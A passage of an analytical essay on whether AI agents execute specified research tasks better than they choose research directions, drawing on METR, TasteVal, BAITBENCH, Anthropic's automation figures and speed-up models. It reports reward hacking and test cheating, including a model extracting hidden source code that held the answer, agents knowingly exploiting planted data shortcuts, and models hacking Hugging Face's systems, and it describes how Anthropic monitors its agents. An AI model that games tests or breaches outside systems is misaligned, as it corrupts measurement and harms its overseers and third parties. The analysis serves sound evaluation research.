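| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
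| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold, and it considers none of the three figures robust.

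The figures differ so much partly because METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths, and a moderate change in success on the longest tasks can change the estimate greatly. Suppose the log-odds of success fall by 0.5 each time the task length doubles. A model that solves 45% of 16-hour tasks then has a horizon of about 12 hours, and one that solves 80% of them has a horizon of about 109 hours.

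No way of scoring cheating gives a reliable measure of execution. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do as specified, while counting it as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which may be wrong.

Agents can also inflate a score without touching the test software. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in the data of three prediction tasks. In one task, each row comes from a source such as a user or device, and each source has its own offset that the other data can't predict. The same sources appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up the offsets, but this doesn't help on a hidden test with new sources.

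Language-model judges classified 57.1% of the runs by seven agents as reward hacking, meaning they raised the score in a way that doesn't carry over to new data. On the task with repeated sources, the rate was 82.5%. Adding a prompt rule against such shortcuts lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

These rates don't apply to ordinary benchmarks, because Prasad and colleagues built the tasks to tempt agents and told them to raise the public score. But the results also complicate the first premise, because a high score on a specified task can hide poor judgment as well as poor execution. Noticing that a gain won't hold up on new data is part of interpreting results, and six of the seven agents showed in most of their hacked runs that they had recognised the problem.

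Cheating is a less likely explanation for the best results in TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn had an auditing agent check every run, and it flagged none of the official submissions from Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0. The auditor was based on Opus 5.5, although people confirmed the submissions it did flag.

Runs can show false progress even when the agent doesn't cheat. When METR re-tested the final code from its agents' attempts at the speedrun, the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, but those from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 remained.

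An agent that tries many changes and keeps the best score will usually appear to make progress, because some measurements are lucky. If timings have a standard deviation of 0.5%, the best of 100 changes that have no effect will look about 1.25% faster on average. METR estimates that finding a real 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, so this false gain would look like the result of more than $3,000 of labour.

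### Code that passes tests but isn't good enough

Automatic tests can also pass code that people would reject. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems from open-source projects, with solutions graded by automatic tests. In a study by METR (2026), four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 solutions from five models, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

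Some of the rejected code was merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions, but some didn't fix the problem or broke something else. METR's *Research Update* (2025), which covers an earlier, smaller study, lists other faults that can make working code unacceptable, such as missing documentation and too few tests.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because they had one attempt each, while human developers usually get comments and revise. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The reviews are good evidence that test scores overstated how well models from that period executed real coding work, but they don't show how large the error is for current models.

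### Judgment scores can be too low

Open-ended projects require execution as well as judgment. Some of the failures Kirgis and colleagues recorded, such as exceeding a page limit, were failures of execution. Their graders also knew that an agent had written the papers.

There have also been very few runs. After two failures in two attempts, the highest success rate consistent with the result at the 95% level is

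1 − √0.05 ≈ 78%.

Ten failures in a row would lower this limit to about 26%. The argument that the agents have weak judgment therefore rests mostly on their logs.

Agents have probably also had less practice at open-ended research than at tasks a program can score, because developers can easily train models on the latter. METR notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it trains models on the NanoGPT speedrun. In one place in its post, METR says such training would make an agent's result look too weak, and in another that it would make the result look too good. The second seems more likely, since practice on a problem normally helps.

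A gap caused by lack of practice would still be real for anyone who uses the model today. But it would result from how companies have trained their models so far, and it might close quickly if they found a good way to train on open-ended work.

Researchers often have to work without a metric, so the missing metric is not a measurement error either. If agents do worse without one, a fair test should detect it. A more serious problem is that no skilled researcher tried the shadow-evaluation questions in six days, so there is no human comparison under the same conditions.

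### The scores are hard to compare

Automated tests nearly always give the same code the same result, but human reviewers are less consistent. METR had maintainers review 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, without telling them this, and they accepted only 68%. Adjusting for this reduced the gap between the models' pass rates with tests and with maintainers from 34.9 to 24.2 percentage points, so nearly a third of the apparent gap came from the grading.

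Grading is also inconsistent for research papers, since conference committees often disagree about which ones to accept. A fair comparison would grade agents' papers alongside human papers and report the difference. Inconsistent grading is unlikely to fully explain the results of the shadow evaluations, though, because overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 are well below the standard for acceptance.

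Scores also depend on how much work others have already done. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while an agent picks quickly but can reach only the lower ones.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples and the agent can reach 70. Given enough time, it picks 70 if the tree is untouched. If people have already picked half of the apples at every height, it picks only 35. If another agent of the same height has been there first, it picks none. The agent is equally capable in all three cases.

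Two speedrun experiments show how much the starting point could matter. In Prime Intellect's August experiment, Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between an older recipe and the best human claim. METR started its agents from a script that people had been improving for almost two years, and people became better value than the agents after at most about $3,000 of spending. At $2,500 per 1% speed-up, that amount buys a speed-up of roughly 1.2%. The experiments also used different models and rules, so the starting point isn't the only reason for the contrast. Still, a comparison of agents' execution with their judgment could come out very differently depending on which result it used.

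Comparing the two abilities requires a single scale, such as performance relative to the same group of experts. The compute multiplier is such a scale for experiment design. But Jaffe and Sherburn used a single coding agent throughout and didn't score it against human programmers, so the multiplier can't measure the size of the gap.

### Feedback or length instead of judgment

Agents may do well when success is clearly defined and quick to check, and badly otherwise, whether a task calls for execution or judgment. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, reports as evidence for this that models did worse on less structured, or "messier", tasks. It also notes that realistic tasks, unlike the paper's own, rarely have automatic scoring and often involve other agents, limited resources, changing conditions and a need for high reliability.

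These factors affect both kinds of work. Repairing a live system that other people keep changing is messy, even if the repair is fully specified. Choosing between ten training methods when a leaderboard scores each one takes judgment but isn't very messy. Most of the evidence compares clean execution with messy judgment, so it can't separate the two explanations. The other two combinations are more informative:

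| | Clear standard of success | Standard partly unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Models' code passes the tests | Maintainers would reject roughly half of that code |
| Judgment | The best model beats the experts in TasteVal | Models in TasteVal lose half or more of their efficiency; authors reject both shadow papers |

Results get worse from left to right in both rows. In the left-hand column, the best recent models do well at both kinds of work, at least when the judgment consists of designing experiments. This suggests that an unclear standard is a large part of the problem. But some of the evidence is weak, because the maintainers reviewed older models and the drop in TasteVal wasn't statistically significant.

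Length could also explain some of the failures. If an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work, its chance of finishing a task of length t is

0.5^(t / h),

where h is its time horizon. METR counts a month of human work as 167 hours. For a task of that length, GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed almost never with a horizon of 11.3 hours, about 20% of the time with 71 hours, and about 65% of the time with 270. Kirgis and colleagues used this model for their repeat run, on a question that had taken people months. Whether length alone could explain its failure therefore depends heavily on how METR counts cheating. (METR fits a different curve, so these percentages are only illustrative.)

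The logs are evidence against task length as the main cause. Both agents in the original shadow evaluations gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, according to Kirgis and colleagues. This doesn't rule length out, because an agent can do much more than ten hours of human work in that time. But the most harmful decisions came early, when the agents still had most of their time and money.

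Feedback is harder to separate from judgment, because research judgment is largely the ability to make good decisions before the results are in. People also find research harder without a score to follow, so feedback could explain the gap only if removing the score hurt agents' performance more than people's.

### Shallow and deep ideas

Another possibility is that agents are limited by the depth of the ideas they can find. METR graded the speedrun records on a four-level scale:

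| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Simple use of a library, or tuning | Upgrading PyTorch, the software that runs the training |
| Moderate | An adaptation that requires expertise | Raising the batch size in three phases |
| Deep | A new idea, or a non-obvious use of one from another field | Adding learned information about pairs of tokens |
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | The Muon optimizer, later used for Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 |

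By April 2026, four records credited an AI agent alongside a person, and none was deep. METR doesn't consider this strong evidence that agents have shallower ideas, because recent human records look similar. If one in five recent human records were deep, four chosen at random would include no deep ones about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). METR also doesn't know how much the people directed the agents, or how many attempts failed.

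An agent told only to reduce the training time has good reason to look for shallow improvements first. Shallow and moderate changes gave about a 21-fold speed-up, out of 31-fold in total. If the gains multiply, deeper ideas directly contributed only about 31 / 21 ≈ 1.5-fold. They were worth more than that, though, because later records built on them and Muon proved useful far beyond the speedrun.

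Cunningham and Shetty conjecture that agents are good at local search, which improves an existing solution in small steps, and worse at finding a distant solution that is much better. This would fit how agents in the shadow evaluations narrowed their hypotheses. The distinction between local and distant search differs from the one between execution and judgment, since choosing the next small step also takes judgment.

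Their model can't test the conjecture, because it defines a low apple as whatever an agent can find. An independent scale like METR's could test it if the graders rated each idea without knowing whose it was. METR's graders did know, because the official records named the contributors.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better test would use the same research questions and separately vary the feedback, the project length and the planner. For example, researchers could choose 12 questions that each have a hidden measure of success. The planner would see a score after every experiment in half of the projects and would know only the question in the rest. Projects would last either two days or two weeks, and either a person or a model would plan the experiments. The same coding agent would implement all of them.

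That makes eight combinations for each question. All eight would be scored on the same hidden measure, and experts who didn't know the planner's identity would judge each project's findings. Each person could attempt a question only once, because they would learn too much from the first attempt.

The important quantity is the human lead, the score of the human plans minus the score of the model plans. Suppose human plans score 80 with the metric and 60 without it, while model plans score 75 with it and 35 without it. The lead grows from 5 points to 25, so 20 of the 25 points depend on the missing metric. If both groups had lost 20 points, the lead would have stayed at 5, and the missing metric would not explain the gap.

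| Human lead | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Similar in all conditions | Agents have weaker judgment in general |
| Large only without the metric | Agents depend more than people on feedback |
| Large only in the longer projects | Agents cope less well with length |
| Small everywhere | Earlier tests exaggerated the gap in judgment |

Skilled people should also implement some of the plans. If this improves the results of the models' plans much more than those of the human plans, the coding agent had put the models' plans at a disadvantage.

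Several existing studies include parts of this design:

| Study | With and without a metric | Different lengths | Plans crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal, by Jaffe and Sherburn | For models only | One budget, with earlier cut-offs analysed afterwards | Human and model plans, one coding agent |
| Plan swapping, by Chen, Zeng and Barros | Always with a metric | No | Plans from two models, each carried out by both |
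| The Stanford execution study | No shared metric | No | Human and model ideas, carried out by people |
| Shadow evaluations, by Kirgis and colleagues | Always without a metric | No | No |

TasteVal comes closest, but its experts always had the metric, so it can't show whether models lose more than people without one.

The full experiment would need 48 projects planned by people. An expert run in TasteVal cost $9,123 on average, so the human side would cost about $440,000 even if the projects were no longer than TasteVal's. A cheaper first step would be to recruit new experts for the four tasks on which Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the metric from models, and to withhold it from the experts as well. With two experts per task, this would cost about $73,000.

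## How research groups divide the work between people and agents

AI companies have had to decide which work to give agents without a clean measurement of the gap between how well agents execute specified tasks and how well they choose research directions. Their decisions are some evidence about that gap, because a company that wants faster progress has a reason to let agents choose directions once they choose well. Most of the published figures come from the companies themselves, especially Anthropic. METR, an outside organization, has checked some of Anthropic's claims.

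### What the code figures count

For May 2026, Anthropic could trace more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code to Claude. This figure is probably a little low as a share of lines, because the tracing misses some of Claude's code and the remaining lines include auto-generated code that nobody wrote by hand. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they also count scripts and experimental code.

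In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If up to 20% of that code didn't come from Claude, people could have written as much as 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 times the 2024 amount. These figures therefore don't show that people write less code than they used to, although one employee reported having written none for about five months.

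Neither figure measures who chose the work. If a researcher spent a week deciding on an experiment and Claude then wrote the code for it in an hour, Claude would get credit for every line.

An automated Claude reviewer now also does part of the checking, reading proposed changes before they enter the codebase. Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai if it had reviewed every change. People still review code, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

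### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels and gives the results for August.

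| Level | What the AI does | What people do | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task | Direct it closely | More than about 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Write the prompt and supervise | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Identifies a problem, decides what to do, then builds, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing | None |

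(The first share comes from subtracting 26% from the "more than 90%" that Anthropic reports for AL3 and AL4 together.)

Only AL5 includes finding the problem, so the 26% is the share of work in which Claude did most of a task that a person had asked for. If a team chose four projects of equal size and gave Claude a short brief for one of them, Claude would lead 25% of the team's work without having chosen any of its directions.

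A high-level prompt can leave Claude a lot to decide. Someone who asks it to find out why long training runs become unstable has chosen the problem but not the approach. Some of the work at AL4 probably includes choosing an approach, but the index can't measure how much.

The measurement is also imperfect because Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings. If two researchers settle on a plan over lunch and only the request to Claude appears in writing, the records will understate their contribution. The rise from under 1% in February is probably more reliable than the exact level in August, since much of this error would affect both months.

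The scale of the work also limits how closely people can supervise it. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. This monitoring is separate from supervision by whoever assigned the task. With so many agents running, researchers probably supervise mostly by checking results, not by following each step.

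### What people ask for and what they get back

When a routine upgrade at Anthropic started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude went through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it found an obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with an estimated two to three days for a person.

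Anthropic counts this among its most open-ended tasks because nobody knew what the answer would look like. It was still close to a specified task in the sense used here, since everyone wanted the jobs to stop crashing and could easily tell when they had.

That difference in meaning affects how to interpret one of the company's most impressive figures. Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the company's most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The figure is good evidence that agents need less help with vague requests, but little evidence of how they perform on research projects with less clear goals.

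People handed over much more of the work to agents in the project on weak models supervising strong ones. The agents shared findings with one another over 800 hours of work. Their computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 per hour. Anthropic describes setting the direction as the only meaningful human role. Providing the scoring rubric was a large part of that role, though, because it gave the agents a score to improve.

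An employee summarised the usual arrangement as "humans have ideas, and the models are able to implement, test and evaluate them". Anthropic reports that its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Easier execution has made the human part harder in one respect, because someone has to turn more of them down.

Handing execution to agents may also make people worse at judging what to try next. Another employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". In the plan-swapping study by Chen, Zeng and Barros, GPT-6 Astra designed much better methods once it could work with the data. If people also learn what to try next by handling experiments themselves, a researcher who reads only an agent's summaries could gradually lose some of the judgment that this division of work depends on. One employee's account is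 weak evidence of this, but the risk deserves attention.

### How good Claude's next steps are

Anthropic has also tested Claude's research judgment on its own researchers' work. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating something, such as a model's poor score on a benchmark. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

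Anthropic tested the models on 129 moments when the researcher's choice had turned out badly. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time and the newer Mythos Preview 64%. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Mythos Preview's higher score on the first set is a real improvement over Opus 4.5, but it doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the researchers.

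How the model would do overall depends on how often researchers take bad steps. If a fraction w of moments are like the first set and the rest are like the second, the model's share of wins is

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w).

With one bad step in four, this gives 31%. The model would win more than half the time only if about 68% of the researchers' steps were detours, which seems unlikely. (The 20% figure covers several models, so Mythos Preview may do somewhat better than this.)

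Hindsight probably distorts both results. The judge knew where the researcher's step had led, but nobody had tried the model's step. That favours the model when the researcher's step failed and favours the researcher when it worked. A fairer comparison would choose moments at random and try both steps.

Even a perfect version of this test would leave out the choice of problem, since the researcher had already decided what to investigate.

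### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI uses a different milestone, an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached this goal by its own measurements, and added that "people still set our research priorities".

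The definition therefore covers execution and leaves the choice of direction to people. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people also had to help with execution, intervening in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. A success rate that includes such tasks measures what a person and an agent can do together, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 76%, which excludes sessions that needed correction.

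OpenAI's next goal is an AI system that would take over more of the researcher's role. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as saying it is making strong progress towards building, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment.

### What outsiders have checked

The broadest outside evidence is the METR assessment cited by Kanke, which found no sign that agents set research agendas or budgets at four frontier labs. The assessment is probably the *Frontier Risk Report (Feb–Mar 2026)*, which METR's *Featured Research* lists under May 19. If so, it covers a period when, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led hardly any of the company's research. It is not evidence of how the labs worked that autumn.

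METR's later work at Anthropic is more detailed, but it covers only one company. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that people at Anthropic told METR that research advances mainly with AI assistance, and much less through fully autonomous contributions. METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

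This finding is consistent with Claude leading 26% of the work in August if most of the tasks Claude leads are not the ones that matter most for progress. A reply by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), supports this reading. He summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

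METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to models, and it could report that the redactions had affected its evidence. But on the division of work, it relied partly on what Anthropic's staff told it.

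Staff estimates of how much AI increases their output are a particular reason for caution. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR research showing that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. By October, users of the company's best internal model put the figure at around 12 times in informal Slack polls. METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because individual gains don't produce an equal gain for the company.

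Anthropic previously used a staff survey to support a safety argument. METR (2026) reviewed the automated R&D section of the company's February risk report and found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the survey's sample size, the wording and detail of its questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

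Companies can also understate what AI is doing. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Self-reports can therefore err in either direction, so it isn't safe to discount every company figure.

### Poor choices or a wish for control

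People seem to keep the choice of research direction both because agents choose badly and because people don't want to give up control.

In its June account, Anthropic mostly gives the first reason. It says people are still better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. The test on strong next steps and METR's finding about the most important contributions both support this.

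The company has also argued for human control on safety grounds. Jared Kaplan (2026), its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" because researchers are so uncertain about alignment. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training for safety reasons after its models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

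But people can keep control without choosing every project themselves. A research lead could let agents propose all the projects and then approve or reject each one. If agents' proposals were as good as the researchers' own, a company worried only about control would probably work this way, since it would get more good ideas. People still supply much of the direction, which suggests that agents' weaker judgment is also an important reason, at least at Anthropic through October 2026. As agents get better at choosing projects, control should become the more important reason.

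A company could test whether its agents need people to choose among their proposals. It would record the proposals before researchers decide which to pursue, then run a random sample of the rejected ones. If the rejected proposals did about as well as the accepted ones, the researchers' selection would be adding little, and a desire for control would better explain why they still choose. If the rejected proposals did much worse, the company would have good evidence that its agents still need people to choose for them.

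## How much faster research goes when only implementation is automated

If agents do the implementing while people still choose the directions, the time people need limits how fast research can go. A project might take 100 hours, with 60 spent writing code, debugging it and running experiments, and 40 spent choosing the approach and interpreting the results. Agents that work ten times as fast would cut the 60 hours to 6 and the whole project to 46, making it about 2.2 times as fast. Even if agents needed no time at all, the 40 human hours would remain, so the project could go at most 2.5 times as fast.

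Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, which originally described the gain from running part of a program on many processors:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of time spent on implementation and s is how many times faster implementation becomes.

| Share of time spent on implementation | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
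| 60% | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 2.50 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

Further improvements to the agents soon save little time. In the example, people's work takes 40 of the remaining 46 hours. Doubling the agents' speed again would save 3 hours, while halving the time people need would save 20.

### When cheap implementation changes the work

The formula can underestimate the gain because it assumes that people don't change how they work. If testing an idea takes little effort, they can spend less time thinking about each one and try more.

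Suppose that 40 hours of thought produces an idea that works half the time, and 4 hours produces one that works 20% of the time. When implementation takes 60 hours, the careful strategy takes 100 / 0.5 = 200 hours per success and the quick one takes 64 / 0.2 = 320. When implementation takes 6 hours, the careful strategy takes 46 / 0.5 = 92 hours and the quick one takes 10 / 0.2 = 50. Switching to the quick strategy therefore makes research four times as fast, which exceeds the limit of 2.5 that would apply if each idea still took 40 hours of thought. This is possible because faster testing replaces some of the judgment. The automated search by Si and colleagues succeeded similarly by running hundreds of mostly unhelpful ideas and keeping the few that worked.

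But to run one experiment every 10 hours instead of every 100, this researcher needs ten times as much computing. If the lab's GPUs were already busy and it can't get more, the researcher still runs one experiment per 100 hours and gets one success per 200. Faster coding then only gives the researcher time to choose each experiment more carefully.

The formula can also overestimate the gain. If 20 of the 60 implementation hours are spent waiting for training runs, faster coding can't shorten them. The project then takes 40 + 20 + 4 = 64 hours, and the speed-up falls from 2.2 to 1.6. People also have to check work they didn't do, which is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. With five hours of checking per attempt, the quick strategy would take 75 hours per success instead of 50.

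### Replacing compute with labour

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function. A common one is

R = [a·L^ρ + (1 − a)·E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where R is the rate of research progress, L is research labour by people and agents, and E is the compute available for experiments. All three start at 1. The weight a measures how much labour matters at the start, and ρ measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. At ρ = 1, a lab can always make up for missing compute with a fixed amount of extra labour. The lower ρ is, the more the scarcer input holds research back. At ρ = −1, with compute fixed, the function is the same as Amdahl's law, with a in place of p and L in place of s.

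Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If a lab divides its money efficiently, an input's share of spending equals the percentage gain from having 1% more of it, so a is about 1/3. Making implementation ten times faster raises L only to 2.17 when p is 60%. With compute fixed, the speed-ups are:

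| ρ | Implementation 10 times faster | All research labour 10 times greater | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 4.0 | No limit |
| 0 (the limiting case L^a·E^(1−a)) | 1.3 | 2.2 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| −1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Extremely negative | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

As long as agents speed up only implementation, research goes perhaps 20% to 40% faster, and the value of ρ makes little difference. Once AI can also supply judgment, labour could grow much further, and the speed-up would depend mainly on ρ. The dispute over ρ is hard to settle with current data because values that imply very different speed-ups later imply nearly the same speed-up today.

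Nobody has a good estimate of ρ. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two members of Cunningham's team, tried to infer it from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs could randomly vary the labour and compute each team gets. An easier option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

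Some researchers expect labour to replace compute fairly easily. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that this is easier in AI research than in the fields where economists have measured it. It concludes that there is a good chance compute won't slow a software intelligence explosion until its late stages. In such an explosion, AI systems rapidly improve AI software without needing more hardware.

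The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* suggested that labs might do this by running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early, or working on things like scaffolds that don't need large training runs. They guessed that abundant AI labour would make progress between 2 and 20 times as fast, but stressed how uncertain they were. If that labour is effectively unlimited and a is 1/3, their range corresponds to a ρ between about −0.6 and −0.1. Their scenario also includes AI that chooses research directions well, so even a twofold speedup may be too high an estimate for agents that only implement.

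Jaffe and Sherburn tested this trade-off on a small scale. They made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, which raised its compute efficiency by a factor of 1.38 and its total cost by 53%. The 95% interval for the efficiency factor, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1 (no improvement), so this is only weak evidence that extra thought can replace experiments.

### Estimates of the speed-up so far

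Published figures for 2025 and 2026 disagree partly because they measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which AI made software engineers less productive, and a 2026 METR survey in which technical workers estimated that AI multiplied their productivity by 1.4 to 2. Anthropic's research staff gave a median estimate of about 4. Its engineers merged eight times as much code as in 2024.

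In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) lists reasons why code output may exceed useful output. AI code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same thing. People may also be producing low-stakes code more than 20 times as fast, although it is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. At 20 times the speed and 5% of the value, the gain disappears (20 × 0.05 = 1). Some researchers may also be writing code with AI because they enjoy it, even though the code contributes nothing to their research.

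Anthropic's estimate for the whole company is much lower than the staff figures. According to METR, the system card for Anthropic's Mythos model puts the overall R&D speed-up "well short of" twofold.

This is compatible with the survey, because extra labour doesn't bring extra compute. If a is 1/3 and ρ is 0, making researchers 4 times as productive speeds up research only 4^(1/3) ≈ 1.6-fold, and doubling the speed of research would take an 8-fold productivity gain. The note's guess is that a gain of about 3.5-fold would be enough, which implies that a is about 0.55. With that value, making implementation ten times faster would speed up research about 1.5-fold instead of 1.3-fold.

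Anthropic's estimate may already be out of date. In October, staff reported a 12-fold gain in informal polls, which would mean a company-wide speed-up of about 2.3 times even if *a* is 1/3, though the polls are very weak evidence.

### Coding and taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats coding and research taste as separate abilities. Automating coding lets a project implement experiments faster, until compute becomes the constraint. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable. In simplified form,

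research effort = taste × experiments completed.

Doubling taste therefore has the same effect as doubling the number of experiments, but doesn't require more GPUs. So the forecasters expect further gains in coding to matter less and less, while taste remains important.

Their first milestone is an "Automated Coder", which can replace a project's entire coding staff. The next is a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which has research taste as good as the best human's and makes human researchers unnecessary. Between the two, agents do all the coding, but the best human researchers are still better at choosing directions. How long this period lasts depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the agents' taste is at the start, and how quickly it improves.

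In AI Futures Project's model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. A 2026 update explains that the resulting speed-up grows roughly exponentially at first, and faster as full automation approaches. The last few tasks matter so much because of Amdahl's law. If agents do their part instantly, going from 90% to 99% automation raises the maximum speed-up from 10-fold to 100-fold.

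After the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, some simulations reach superintelligence within months, while in others progress stalls until more compute is available. The fastest simulations usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste alone makes each doubling of AI capabilities quicker than the last.

Progress speeds up only if research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Suppose each doubling of capability takes twice as much research effort as the one before. If taste becomes 2.3 times as good between doublings, the next doubling takes 2 / 2.3 ≈ 87% as long as the last. If taste becomes only 1.7 times as good, the next doubling takes about 18% longer.

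The AI Futures Project warns that only some of the model's parameter values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses fewer parameters and deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median forecast is that AI will automate more than 99% of AI R&D by late 2032, and in most of its simulations research output is 300 to 3,000 times greater by 2035. A large acceleration may therefore be possible without a taste-only singularity, but it requires automating far more than implementation.

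### Putting TasteVal's trend into the model

Kokotajlo guesses that taste doubles with about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Jaffe and Sherburn ran 10,000 simulations to test the effect of replacing this guess with TasteVal's 4.6 points, keeping Kokotajlo's August 2026 values for everything else. The change raised the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88%, and the chance of superintelligence before 2030 from 46% to 69%.

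They assume the trend since December 2025 will continue. Before then, taste on their tasks doubled every 15.7 points, about half as fast as Kokotajlo assumes. His forecast would be faster if the recent trend continued and slower if the older one returned.

Even the recent trend is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling. TasteVal gives some reason to expect faster improvement than Kokotajlo's original value of 8 implies, but it doesn't rule that value out.

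The calculation assumes that problem choice improves as quickly as experiment design, and that progress on one-GPU tasks with quick, reliable scores carries over to research at the largest labs. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress could slow if further gains require new ideas. But they also see reasons why experimental taste might improve faster than they measured. Labs run many experiments in parallel, which may reward good design even more, and they may not yet be training models specifically for taste.

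### Feedback loops and narrow progress

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or compute. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency, which halves the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, raises the ECI by about

6.5 × ln 2 ≈ 4.5 points.

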